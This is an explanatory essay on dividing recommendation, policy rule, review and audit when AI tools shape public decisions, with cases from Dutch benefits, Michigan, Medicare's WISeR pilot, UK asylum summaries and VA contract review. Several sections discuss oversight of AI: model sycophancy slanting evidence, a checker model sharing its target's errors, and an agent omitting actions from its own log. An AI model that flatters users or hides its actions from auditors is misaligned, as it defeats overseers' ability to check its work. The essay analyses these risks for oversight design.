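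A strict recovery rule determined what happened next. Suppose childcare cost a mother €14,000, of which the state paid €12,000 and she was supposed to pay €2,000. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,500, the tax authority reclaimed the whole €12,000 rather than adjusting the benefit to reflect the missing €500. The authority said that the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could consider whether a recovery was proportionate.

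In 2017 the National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 families whom investigators had targeted because they used the same childminding agency, and had recommended compensation. The advice was not binding, and the tax authority mostly did not follow it. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair was an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

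The model affected which families came under suspicion, and an auditor with access to its indicators could have stopped the discrimination without changing any law. The recovery rule determined how much a family lost. An independent official who knew exactly why the mother's case was in her queue would still have had to ask for €12,000 back. The courts were independent throughout, but for years they upheld this rule, which did the most damage. Many of the families also came to the authority's attention through human investigations that involved no score, such as the one into the childminding agency. It is therefore misleading to describe the scandal mainly as a failure of an algorithm.

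### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with employers' and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, or gave certain answers, the system could find that she had committed fraud. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. Michigan fined people up to four times the amount of the overpayment and could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

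The agency stopped these automatic findings in 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and concluded that 93% were wrong. A fuller review in 2017 also covered cases in which staff had played some part.

| | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The second row suggests that people helped, although a 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud. The two groups probably contained different kinds of case, so the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure how many mistakes the staff caught. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud had still been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

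That distinction matters because fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent. The system produced a flag, and the program's rule treated the flag and the claimant's silence as proof. Most of the harm came from this merger of recommendation and decision. If officials had needed to give evidence that each claimant had lied, they could not have done so in most of the 34,200 cases, even under the same law and penalties. The fourfold fine made every wrong finding much more expensive, but separating the roles would not have reduced it for anyone who had lied. The state's auditor reported on MiDAS in 2016, after the automatic findings had ended.

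### Medicare's contractors

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Under traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely needed approval before treating patients. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors in those states must either request approval for certain services or have their claims reviewed before payment. The pilot initially covered 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain.

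CMS hired six technology companies to do the reviews and encouraged them to use AI. Software can help a company approve a request quickly, but a licensed clinician must review every denial. The decision then goes to one of the regional contractors that have long processed Medicare claims, and the contractor pays or refuses the claim based on that decision.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from May, concludes that this arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the technology companies. The contractors still formally deny the claims, but the companies' determinations bind them. GAO also concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that created WISeR before the notice took effect. The health department argued that the notice was only guidance and that WISeR did not change what Medicare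 covers. GAO rejected the first argument and answered the second by noting that a different decision-maker, with new technology and different pay, could change which claims succeed under the same criteria.

One company therefore runs the recommendation software, provides the clinical review, and in effect makes the decision. The company does not set the policy, because Medicare's coverage criteria come from law and from published national and local decisions. But EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for records about the programme, points out that the public knows little about the AI systems. An outsider cannot tell which requests a company approves automatically and which it sends to a clinician.

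### Payment for denials

The regional contractors are paid based on the cost of their reviews, while the technology companies receive a share of the money Medicare does not spend. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment when it denies a request, based on the region's average Medicare spending on that service. It earns only one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. The company must also bear the cost of reviewing resubmissions, which are unlimited. CMS cuts payments to companies whose decisions are late or inaccurate, but EFF found in the released records that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%.

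Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. It correctly denies 1,000 requests and considers whether to be stricter. If it wrongly denied another 500, doctors would get 300 of those reversed and give up on the other 200.

| | Correct denials only | With 500 wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that stand | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Pay before the quality cut | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Quality cut | None | 10% |
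| Final pay | $100,000 | $108,000 |

The company gains $8,000 by being wrong 500 times, less the cost of the extra reviews. If it made only 200 wrong denials, with the same proportions, 80 would stand and its final pay would fall to $97,200. The penalty in this example discourages a small number of wrong denials but not a large number. CMS has stronger sanctions, such as withholding payment or removing a company from the programme. These numbers are also invented, and companies may not have reasoned this way. But the clinician who reviews a denial works for an organisation that earns nothing by approving the request, and clinicians can show automation bias like anyone else.

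### Results from the first months

According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. High denial rates could mean that doctors had been requesting a lot of unnecessary care, as CMS suspected. The results of human review are better evidence of whether the denials were justified. AASM, an association for sleep medicine, relays figures for Texas from a *Washington Post* analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit. The company there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, so 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or 58%, eventually succeeded. These figures were relayed through several sources, and some of those requests may simply have lacked a document. Even so, this is a poor record for a first decision meant to save time.

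Delay caused harm that a later approval could not undo. According to Senator Cantwell's office, a former mailman with scoliosis in Washington State waited more than seven weeks for an injection that the programme first denied and then approved. He could not leave the house or drive in the meantime. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days.

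Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. The Arizona company blamed a compressed start and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

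Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records in the six pilot states with those elsewhere (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026) adds that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall. He also notes that the data included patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may have been larger.

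The researchers cannot yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and the results do not show how much of the fall came from denials. Some doctors may have stopped making requests, and reviewers and appeal bodies would not see those cases. Data from Ohio might show whether this happened. The state's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. If it did so, and injections in Ohio still fell during those weeks, paperwork alone must have put some doctors off.

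### The government's defence

CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. It says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it chose services with a history of fraud, waste or misuse, some of which can injure patients who do not need them. It excluded emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay. It wants companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria. Patients keep all their rights of appeal. Paying for unnecessary back injections also harms people, including the patients who receive them, and the savings from a programme that cut only those injections would be justified.

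CMS also says it will audit the companies' decisions. These audits are closer to supervision than to independent audit, because CMS designed the programme and wants it to save money. CMS confronted the companies within weeks, faster than any of the overseers in Australia or the Netherlands, but the public saw the letters only because EFF sued. CMS also plans a separate evaluation against a matched comparison group, which could answer some of the researchers' questions if it examines patients' health as well as spending.

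In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11, 2026.

Unlike in the Dutch case, few people have called WISeR's coverage criteria themselves cruel. Under the same criteria, a clinician with nothing to gain from a denial would still refuse some requests, and patients would still wait for an answer. To find out how much the payment method adds to this, CMS could send copies of a random sample of requests to clinicians who earn a fixed fee and cannot see the company's recommendation. If these clinicians approved many requests that the companies had denied, CMS would know that the problem lay in who was deciding and how it paid them.

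## Language models that prepare the case file

A language model can shape a decision without recommending anything. The official then has no recommendation to reject, unlike a clinician who reviews a Medicare denial. Suppose the housing office drops its score and instead gives the official a one-page summary of each file, written by a language model. The summary of the care worker's file states that her recorded income doubled in October and that she reported no change of job. Both statements are true, but it leaves out the two October payslips on page 14.

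The official can still continue the payment on her own signature, but nothing on the page gives her a reason to. She could find a false statement in the summary by comparing it with the file, but when the summary omits something, she has no statement to compare. The auditor also can't calculate an adherence rate, because there is no recommendation to follow.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that whoever controls the record can gain power while the formal right to decide stays where it was. Niu draws on imperial China, where the emperor had the final say but could not read every report from the provinces. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. He might, for example, approve a campaign before learning of a famine. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply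 to each document. The emperor could write his own reply, but he usually approved theirs in red ink.

Niu sees both kinds of control in current software. A search tool ranks documents by their similarity to the question and passes only the top few to the language model, so the official never sees the rest of the list. A drafting tool produces a finished letter that she can approve with a click, but to reject it she has to go back to the papers. Niu also worries about sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to agree with the user. An official who asks for evidence that a claimant is lying may get it even if most of the file supports the claimant.

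The comparison is convincing for search and drafting because it does not depend on anyone wanting power. The eunuchs had interests of their own and a search tool has none, but if either leaves out the famine, the reader misses it. Some evidence also suggests that how good an answer looks is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. In written answers, higher relevance tended to go with lower correctness (a correlation of −0.46), and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The models had no access to outside sources, so a tool that can look up the law should do better.

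Niu's own statistics add little. They cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and suggest that as a country put more public services online, its AI failures became less likely to appear in a public database. The result was statistically significant only in a version with six countries and 48 observations. The database depends on public reports and is not limited to government systems. Niu accepts that fewer recorded failures could also mean that the systems are safer.

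### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has given two such tools to the officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on the claimant's country and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots that ran between May and December 2024.

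| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged (with, without) | 334, 95 | 270, 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users who doubted the output | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The department sampled the decisions and found no effect on their quality. But technical specialists had read every interview summary before officials saw it, and had removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check, which the department no longer carries out. Officials reported their own times, and the numbers were small. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six of 26 people.

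*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. Both run on GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that, in checks since then, the department's specialists examined 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). They reviewed 56 a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

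Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standard has changed. A summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. The failure rate could therefore fail to reflect the problem that Niu describes.

Open Rights Group objects that the department checked only about 0.3% of the summaries, an estimate that assumes roughly 70,000 cases in four months. This is its weakest criticism, since a useful sample can be a tiny share of the caseload, as the auditor's 149 cases were. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, the 15% would imply a true rate of roughly 10% to 20%, which is enough to show a serious problem. A more important criticism is that the department evaluates its own work and plans no independent audit.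 The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that a minister confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped.

The department's main defence is that a person still reads all the evidence. The minister then responsible wrote in an April answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that officials must do so before deciding a claim. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved were spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. This goes slightly too far, because people can read faster when they already know the outline. But the pilot figures imply that the time needed to review a transcript fell from about 72 minutes to 49, and nobody has shown which pages officials now skip. The department could find out by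 recording how long each page stays open on screen.

Claimants would be best placed to spot an omission, since they know what they said, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI. Many gave their interviews in a second language or through an interpreter, and Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that this adds to the risk of misinterpretation. Giving the claimant's lawyer a week to correct the summary would cost little compared with an appeal.

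The borders inspector may examine the Home Office's asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office told WIRED that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" and that it would publish updated evaluations.

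### Contract reviews at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to review contracts, but the model received only the opening pages of each document. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency with no experience of government or health care, wrote a program that used the model to find contracts the VA could cancel. He finished a first version on his second day. ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the code, reports that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". The program valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

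The program gave the model the first 10,000 characters of each contract. In one case, the model entered "not found" in every field and still marked the contract for cancellation, treating it as administrative support. The contract actually paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients and which the full text described as "critical safety devices".

Lavingia had also put the policy rule in the prompt, the written instructions to the model. He told the model to spare direct patient care and flag work that VA staff could do themselves, but gave it little information for judging either. ProPublica found that the only corrections made in response to earlier errors were for contracts the model had failed to flag. Each correction made the policy harsher, as lowering a threshold would, but there was no single number for a manager to approve.

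Lavingia says that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that VA staff corrected the false values. The VA says that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times. That review may have been thorough, but in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA later cancelled. It also reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had counted 655 cancellations in all, but the public record does not show how many of those began with a flag from the program.

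### Logging what the system left out

Niu's main remedy is "negative provenance", which means recording exclusions. For each important output, the system would save a list of the documents that reached the model, those that the search found but the ranking excluded, and the passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a short code for the reason, such as duplication or age. Unlike Caputo's proposed dossier, which would describe a system as a whole, this log would cover each case.

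It would have worked well at the VA. A reviewer who saw that the program had cut off the text of one contract after another at 10,000 characters would have understood the fault within minutes.

It would help much less with asylum interviews. Suppose the model receives the whole transcript, but its summary omits a threat that the claimant described on page 31. The log would show a complete transcript because no ranking step excluded anything. The log also could not list documents that were never in the collection. The policy search tool covers two kinds of Home Office document, so a human rights report that is neither kind would not appear in the log, even as an exclusion.

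A busy official would probably not read the log. If a search found 200 passages and showed her ten, checking the other 190 at 20 seconds each would take 63 minutes, more than the 37 minutes the Home Office's search tool saves. The log would be much more useful to an auditor, who could count across 5,000 cases how often the ranking excluded reports about, say, religious converts, and check whether it treated other groups differently.

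If each sentence in a summary linked to its source page, the screen could also list the pages the summary didn't cite. The official could then turn straight to page 31 of the transcript, or page 14 of the care worker's file. The Home Office's designers left source references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, which looks like a mistake.

Niu would also slow approval down, for example with a compulsory delay or a requirement to inspect the sources. The inspection requirement seems more useful, because an official can wait out a delay without reading anything. The paper also proposes a safety team, independent of the developers, that could block a release. Each output would come with a critique or a case for the opposite result, and the official would record how she resolved the disagreement. Many agencies would probably ask a second model to write that critique.

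### Using a second model to check the first

A second model could read every transcript, which a team of specialists is unlikely to do. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Here, two models are independent if the second is no more likely to be wrong on cases the first got wrong than on other cases. Buying them from different companies does not guarantee independence.

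If an agency accepts an answer whenever both models agree, the number of errors that get through is:

first model's errors × share that the second also gets wrong × share of those on which both give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

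Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model also fails on about ten of the 100 questions the first got wrong, and by chance the two give the same wrong answer on about three of those. If they tend to fail on the same questions, the second might fail on 50 of the 100 and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so 30 errors get through. Each model is 90% accurate in both examples, so an agency could not tell from their accuracy whether their errors were independent.

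An agency could also choose two closely matched models without knowing it. Two of the 71 models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, had no publicly known connection. Yet Kim and colleagues found that they gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong. Choosing better models may not help either, since Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

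These figures may overstate the problem. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all appear to make the same mistake. Summaries can also go wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice answers.

Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models overstated the accuracy of weaker ones, because it accepted errors that it shared with them. It also marked down models that were better than it was. An agency that used a strong new model to audit an older, weaker one could therefore publish an error rate that was too low.

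The agency can test a checker much as it would test its officials, by giving it files with known mistakes and counting how many of the first model's errors it approves. It should also give the checker the original documents, because a model that reads only the care worker's summary cannot find the missing payslips. It would be sensible for the checker to list the main facts from the file before it receives the summary, and for the official to compare the two. An ordinary program could also check that every date and amount in the summary appears in the file. It could not judge which facts matter, but it would be unlikely to make the same errors as a language model.

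### When one agent handles the whole case

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. The housing office's agent might open the care worker's records, work out her income, apply the rule and suspend her payment within a minute. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that review at the end of such a process comes too late, because people already made the important choices when they set the system's goals and data. He wants agencies to decide before deployment what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when it must pause.

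An agency could write such limits into a supplier's contract. But Santoro's main illustration is a hypothetical city, and his real examples include traffic signals and Allegheny County's child welfare score, neither of which makes the final decision in a person's case. The argument for separating an agent's tasks in a benefits office therefore relies mostly on reasoning from simpler systems.

The policy rule can stay outside the model. The agent would report each payday and amount, and an ordinary program would apply a written rule that a named manager had approved, as Finland requires for automated decisions. An auditor could rerun that rule on the same facts and get the same result, which the VA's prompt does not guarantee. The agent would still influence the outcome through the facts it reported. If it recorded the care worker's two paydays as a pay rise, the program would apply the rule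 correctly and still stop her rent. Leaving the threshold out of the agent's instructions would at least keep the threshold from influencing which facts the agent selects.

The official must therefore be able to open the original documents without going through the agent. If she has to ask the agent for the payslips, she may get another summary. An authority that gave its officials only summaries would also find it hard to show that it had met its duty to inquire under English law.

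The audit log should come from the systems that the agent uses, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out of it too. The document store would record every file the agent opened, and the payments system would record every instruction it sent. The agent would not have permission to edit either record. An auditor could see that the agent had never opened page 14, but not why. If the agent sent an instruction to stop a payment, the payments system could also hold that instruction until an official approved it. This would protect the care worker only if the official looked at the payslips before approving it.

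## The argument for separation, premise by premise

An agency that makes its payments system hold an AI agent's instruction until an official approves it is assuming that the roles in a public decision should be separate. People have several reasons for believing this, and some of those reasons justify much more separation than others. The full argument has five premises:

1. Trading one group's harm against another's is a political choice, so it needs a decision-maker who has the authority to make it and must answer for it.
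2. The people who build predictions lack that authority.
3. An independent checker catches errors that the maker misses.
4. No one should judge their own work.
5. Distinct roles let citizens and courts find out who is responsible.

Therefore, the recommendation, the policy rule, the review and the audit should be separate.

In the conclusion, "separate" could mean distinct steps, different people or different organisations. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the benefits of separation outweigh its drawbacks. Someone could accept all five stated premises and still reject the conclusion for a town with 400 claims and three staff.

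### Who may trade one harm for another

In the office with 10,000 claims, no fact about the claims could settle whether the threshold should be 0.2 or 0.8. In the EU's basic food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (European Parliament and Council, 2002), lawmakers similarly recognised that a scientific assessment cannot always supply everything a food safety decision needs, and that economic, ethical and other factors may legitimately count too.

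This supports only separation by step. Suppose a small town's elected treasurer builds the benefits model herself and sets its threshold. She has the authority to make the trade-off, and voters can remove her for it. She only needs to make the choice openly, as a distinct step, and not leave the software's default of 0.5 in place without thinking about it.

A second person is necessary only if the builder lacks the authority to choose the threshold. Builders usually do lack it, regardless of their competence. An analyst may well understand the consequences of a threshold better than her manager does. But a minister could lawfully delegate the choice to her, and the premise would then be false in her case. The premise is most secure for suppliers, who answer to customers and shareholders. Since a supplier is already a separate organisation, the premise adds only that somebody inside the agency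 must make the choice. Together, the first two premises support at most separation by person.

A critic could reply that the builder makes policy anyway, because choosing what a model predicts also involves value judgements. American regulators faced the same difficulty in regulating chemicals, and a committee spent more than a year working out how to handle it.

### Chemicals in America and food in Europe

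In the early 1980s, American agencies were struggling to defend their decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation. Congress provided for a study of how they assessed such hazards, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report distinguished risk assessment, which describes a substance's likely effects on health, from risk management, which weighs those effects against other considerations and chooses a regulation. This is close to the distinction between a recommendation and a policy rule.

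In the chapter *Recommendations* (National Academies Press), the committee accepted that nobody could make risk assessment completely free of policy. For example, scientists who have tested a chemical only on rats have to assume something about its effect on people, and a cautious assumption leads to stricter regulation. The committee recommended that agencies write uniform guidelines for such assumptions, so that assessors would not choose them one chemical at a time with the result in mind.

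A housing office could likewise decide what counts as an error, and how the model treats missing payslips, before anyone knows how much money each option would save. The score would still contain policy choices, as the critic says, but someone with authority would have made them in advance.

An industry group and a bill in Congress proposed going further, by moving risk assessment into an organisation outside the regulatory agencies. The committee advised against this. It had surveyed how agencies were organised and found no clear evidence that policy influenced the science less where assessors and decision-makers were more separate organisationally. It also thought that isolation would harm the work of both groups. Assessors need to know which options are under consideration so that they can estimate people's exposure under each. Decision-makers need to hear from assessors how uncertain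 the results are and which assumptions they depend on. The committee thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix.

These reasons apply well to benefits software. An analyst who doesn't know that the office can investigate only 1,000 claims cannot test the model at the threshold the office will use. But the evidence is limited. The committee described its own judgements as "necessarily subjective", and finding no clear effect in a handful of agencies does not show that separation has no effect.

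The EU instead chose to separate the organisations. After a series of food crises, it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 to assess risks, while the European Commission and national governments decide how to respond. EFSA can refuse or amend a request for an opinion if it justifies doing so using criteria set in advance, which offers some protection against loaded questions. Yet the lawmakers seem to have shared the American committee's worry about isolation. They wrote that the link between risk assessors and risk managers "should be strengthened", and the regulation's chapter on the *European Food Safety Authority* requires the two sides to cooperate so that their work is coherent.

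Evidence on how well this worked is mixed. *European Commission assesses adequacy of General Food Law*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the Commission's later evaluation found food had become safer, mainly because of the risk-analysis principle that underlies the division. *General Food Law Regulation still fit for purpose*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, mentions that EFSA had trouble recruiting experts to its panels and that the public doubted its independence because of confidentiality rules. That doubt is a problem because lawmakers had created EFSA partly to restore public confidence.

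The evaluation is also weak evidence for separate organisations in particular. The same law introduced other measures, such as tracing food through the supply chain, and the new system covered the whole EU, which left no similar countries for comparison. In *The REFIT Evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018), the Commission acknowledged that nobody had carried out a thorough impact assessment before the law passed. Europe's experience shows that a split between organisations is workable, but not that it works better than the American committee's cheaper alternative, a written assessment done inside the same agency and reviewed by independent scientists.

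A separate assessor also cannot protect the later decision from pressure. *Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance*, an academic study, finds that the non-scientific factors in EU food decisions often reflect the power of large companies and political interests, at the expense of nutrition and health. The study proposes separating those factors from the decision process too, but someone still has to weigh them. An independent team could build an excellent model for the housing office, and a director under pressure to save money could still choose a cruel threshold.

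### What a second checker adds

The premise that an independent checker catches errors needs more qualification than the others, because a checker who relies on the maker's data tends to repeat the maker's mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where every safety system had at least one backup. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed because workers had left its valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

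The operators were the last check on the automatic system. They had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. The operators had not designed the plant and had the authority to override its machinery, but all their evidence came from the machinery's instruments.

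A benefits official is in a similar position if she checks a flag against the income database that the model used. Moving the check to another organisation would not help if that organisation received an extract from the same database. A colleague in the same office who telephones the employer would be a more independent checker than an outside firm working from the agency's spreadsheet. Language models from different suppliers may also make the same errors. The premise therefore supports separation by person, provided the checker also has separate evidence. Gathering that evidence for every case can be expensive, but agencies can afford to do it for a sample.

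A different objection is that people take less care when they know that someone else will check. Let e₀ be the maker's error rate when nobody checks, e₁ her error rate when she expects a check, and c the share of errors that the checker catches. Leaving aside any new errors that the checker introduces, which the earlier error formula covers, the check helps only if

e₁ × (1 − c) < e₀

Dividing both sides by e₀ × (1 − c) gives e₁ / e₀ < 1 / (1 − c). A checker who catches half of all errors is useful unless the maker's error rate doubles, while one who catches a fifth becomes useless if that rate rises by a quarter. In the first housing office, officials caught 35% of the wrong flags, so their review would have achieved nothing if the developers had relied on them and let the number of wrong flags grow by 54%.

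Adding checkers can reduce the share of errors an office catches. Suppose one official working alone catches 50% of errors. The office adds a second, each relies on the other, and each now catches only 25%. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.75², or about 44%.

The American committee expected the opposite effect. It thought that an important benefit of peer review comes before the review begins, because assessors who expect serious scrutiny from eminent scientists are likely to be more careful. This was an opinion, not a measurement, but it is plausible for the kind of review the committee had in mind, in which a panel would give the agency a written evaluation of a particular assessment and the public could read it. A developer gets no such feedback when an official quietly corrects her errors case by case, and she may never learn that she made them.

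The best reply is therefore to send each error back to whoever made it and keep count. An agency could also measure the effect directly by announcing full rechecks in some randomly chosen weeks and none in others, and having an auditor sample decisions from both. If officials made more mistakes in the weeks with rechecks, the agency would know that the rechecks were making them careless, and could compare the extra mistakes with those the rechecks caught.

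### Judging one's own work

Accountants have a long-standing rule that one person should not control a whole transaction. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), usually called the Green Book, sets the rules for American federal agencies and tells managers to consider separating authority over operations, custody of assets and accounting. A clerk who could approve a payment, hold the money and keep the books could pay herself and hide the theft. Agencies may also separate the people who design, test and introduce new software, so that no individual controls every critical stage.

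This method divides duties between people inside one organisation. For the housing office, it would mean that the analyst who built the model could not be its only tester, and could not change the threshold of 70 without a second person's approval. GAO accepts that two employees could still collude.

The precedent applies only partly, because it is mainly aimed at fraud, waste and abuse. Officials were not stealing in the public systems that went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands. Separating colleagues also does little about an incentive they share, such as a director's savings target.

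American administrative law deals with that problem more directly. Many agencies investigate a company, accuse it and then judge the case themselves. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise on the decision. The employee who presides over the hearing may not work under the supervision of investigators or prosecutors. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, published by OpenJurist, the court called this "an internal separation". The Commission still decides whether its own accusations are true. *Separation of Functions* (1984), a law journal article, explains that the restriction applies only to staff below the heads of the agency.

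The Act therefore requires a separate reporting line, which falls between separation by person and separation by organisation. A benefits agency could do the same cheaply. The official who reviews flagged claims would not report to the manager whose budget depends on stopped payments, even if both worked in the same building.

The Act also provides a way to use the maker's knowledge. The presiding employee may consult someone about a disputed fact only if all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. In the housing office, the official could ask the developer why the care worker scored 78, but the question and answer would go into the file, and the care worker could respond to them. The developer would give evidence but would not decide the case. This procedure answers much of the complaint that separation wastes expertise, although it would be too slow for most routine cases.

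American law now sometimes requires a separate organisation, not just a separate reporting line. Caputo notes that in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court moved some civil-penalty cases from agencies to the courts. The Court based its decision on the right to a jury, so it did not rule on internal separation in general.

The case for putting audit in a separate organisation is equally strong. An auditor examines the threshold, the staffing and the results, which are all ultimately the director's work. If the auditor reports to the director, she is judging her own boss, which the 1946 Act prevents at lower levels of an agency. The Act can leave agency heads in a double role partly because outside courts can review their decisions, and benefits claimants need some equivalent. The premise gives little reason to separate the developer from the manager who sets the threshold, because neither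 judges a case or the other's work.

An outside auditor does not need the power to overrule the agency. The American committee wanted its scientific panels to have access to all the agency's data and publish their criticism, but did not want it to be binding, because the agency had to remain responsible for its own decisions. Non-binding criticism leaves the political choice with the people who have the authority to make it. The committee also wanted the panels to review plans before an agency announced them, since agencies listen less to criticism afterwards.

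### Who answers for a failure

The last premise looks the most obvious but faces the most serious objections. Suppose the care worker asks who stopped her rent. The supplier says the score was only advice. The manager says an official decides every case. The official says she followed the office's rule, and the auditor says she can only write reports. All four answers are true, and the care worker gets four because the office separated the roles.

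When many people contribute to a decision, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming the organisation as a whole does not solve it, because that treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. Having a leader publicly "take responsibility" does not help much either, because political leaders who do so usually suffer few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often stops.

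Thompson's partial remedy is to describe failures more precisely. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Nobody in the housing office caused all 260 wrongly stopped payments, but somebody decided that the official's screen would not show payslips. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because competent managers should anticipate common faults, such as an official skimming files when she is asked to sign 400 a day.

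The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson argues that, whether or not anyone deserved punishment, this imprecision left reformers unable to tell which offices to redesign.

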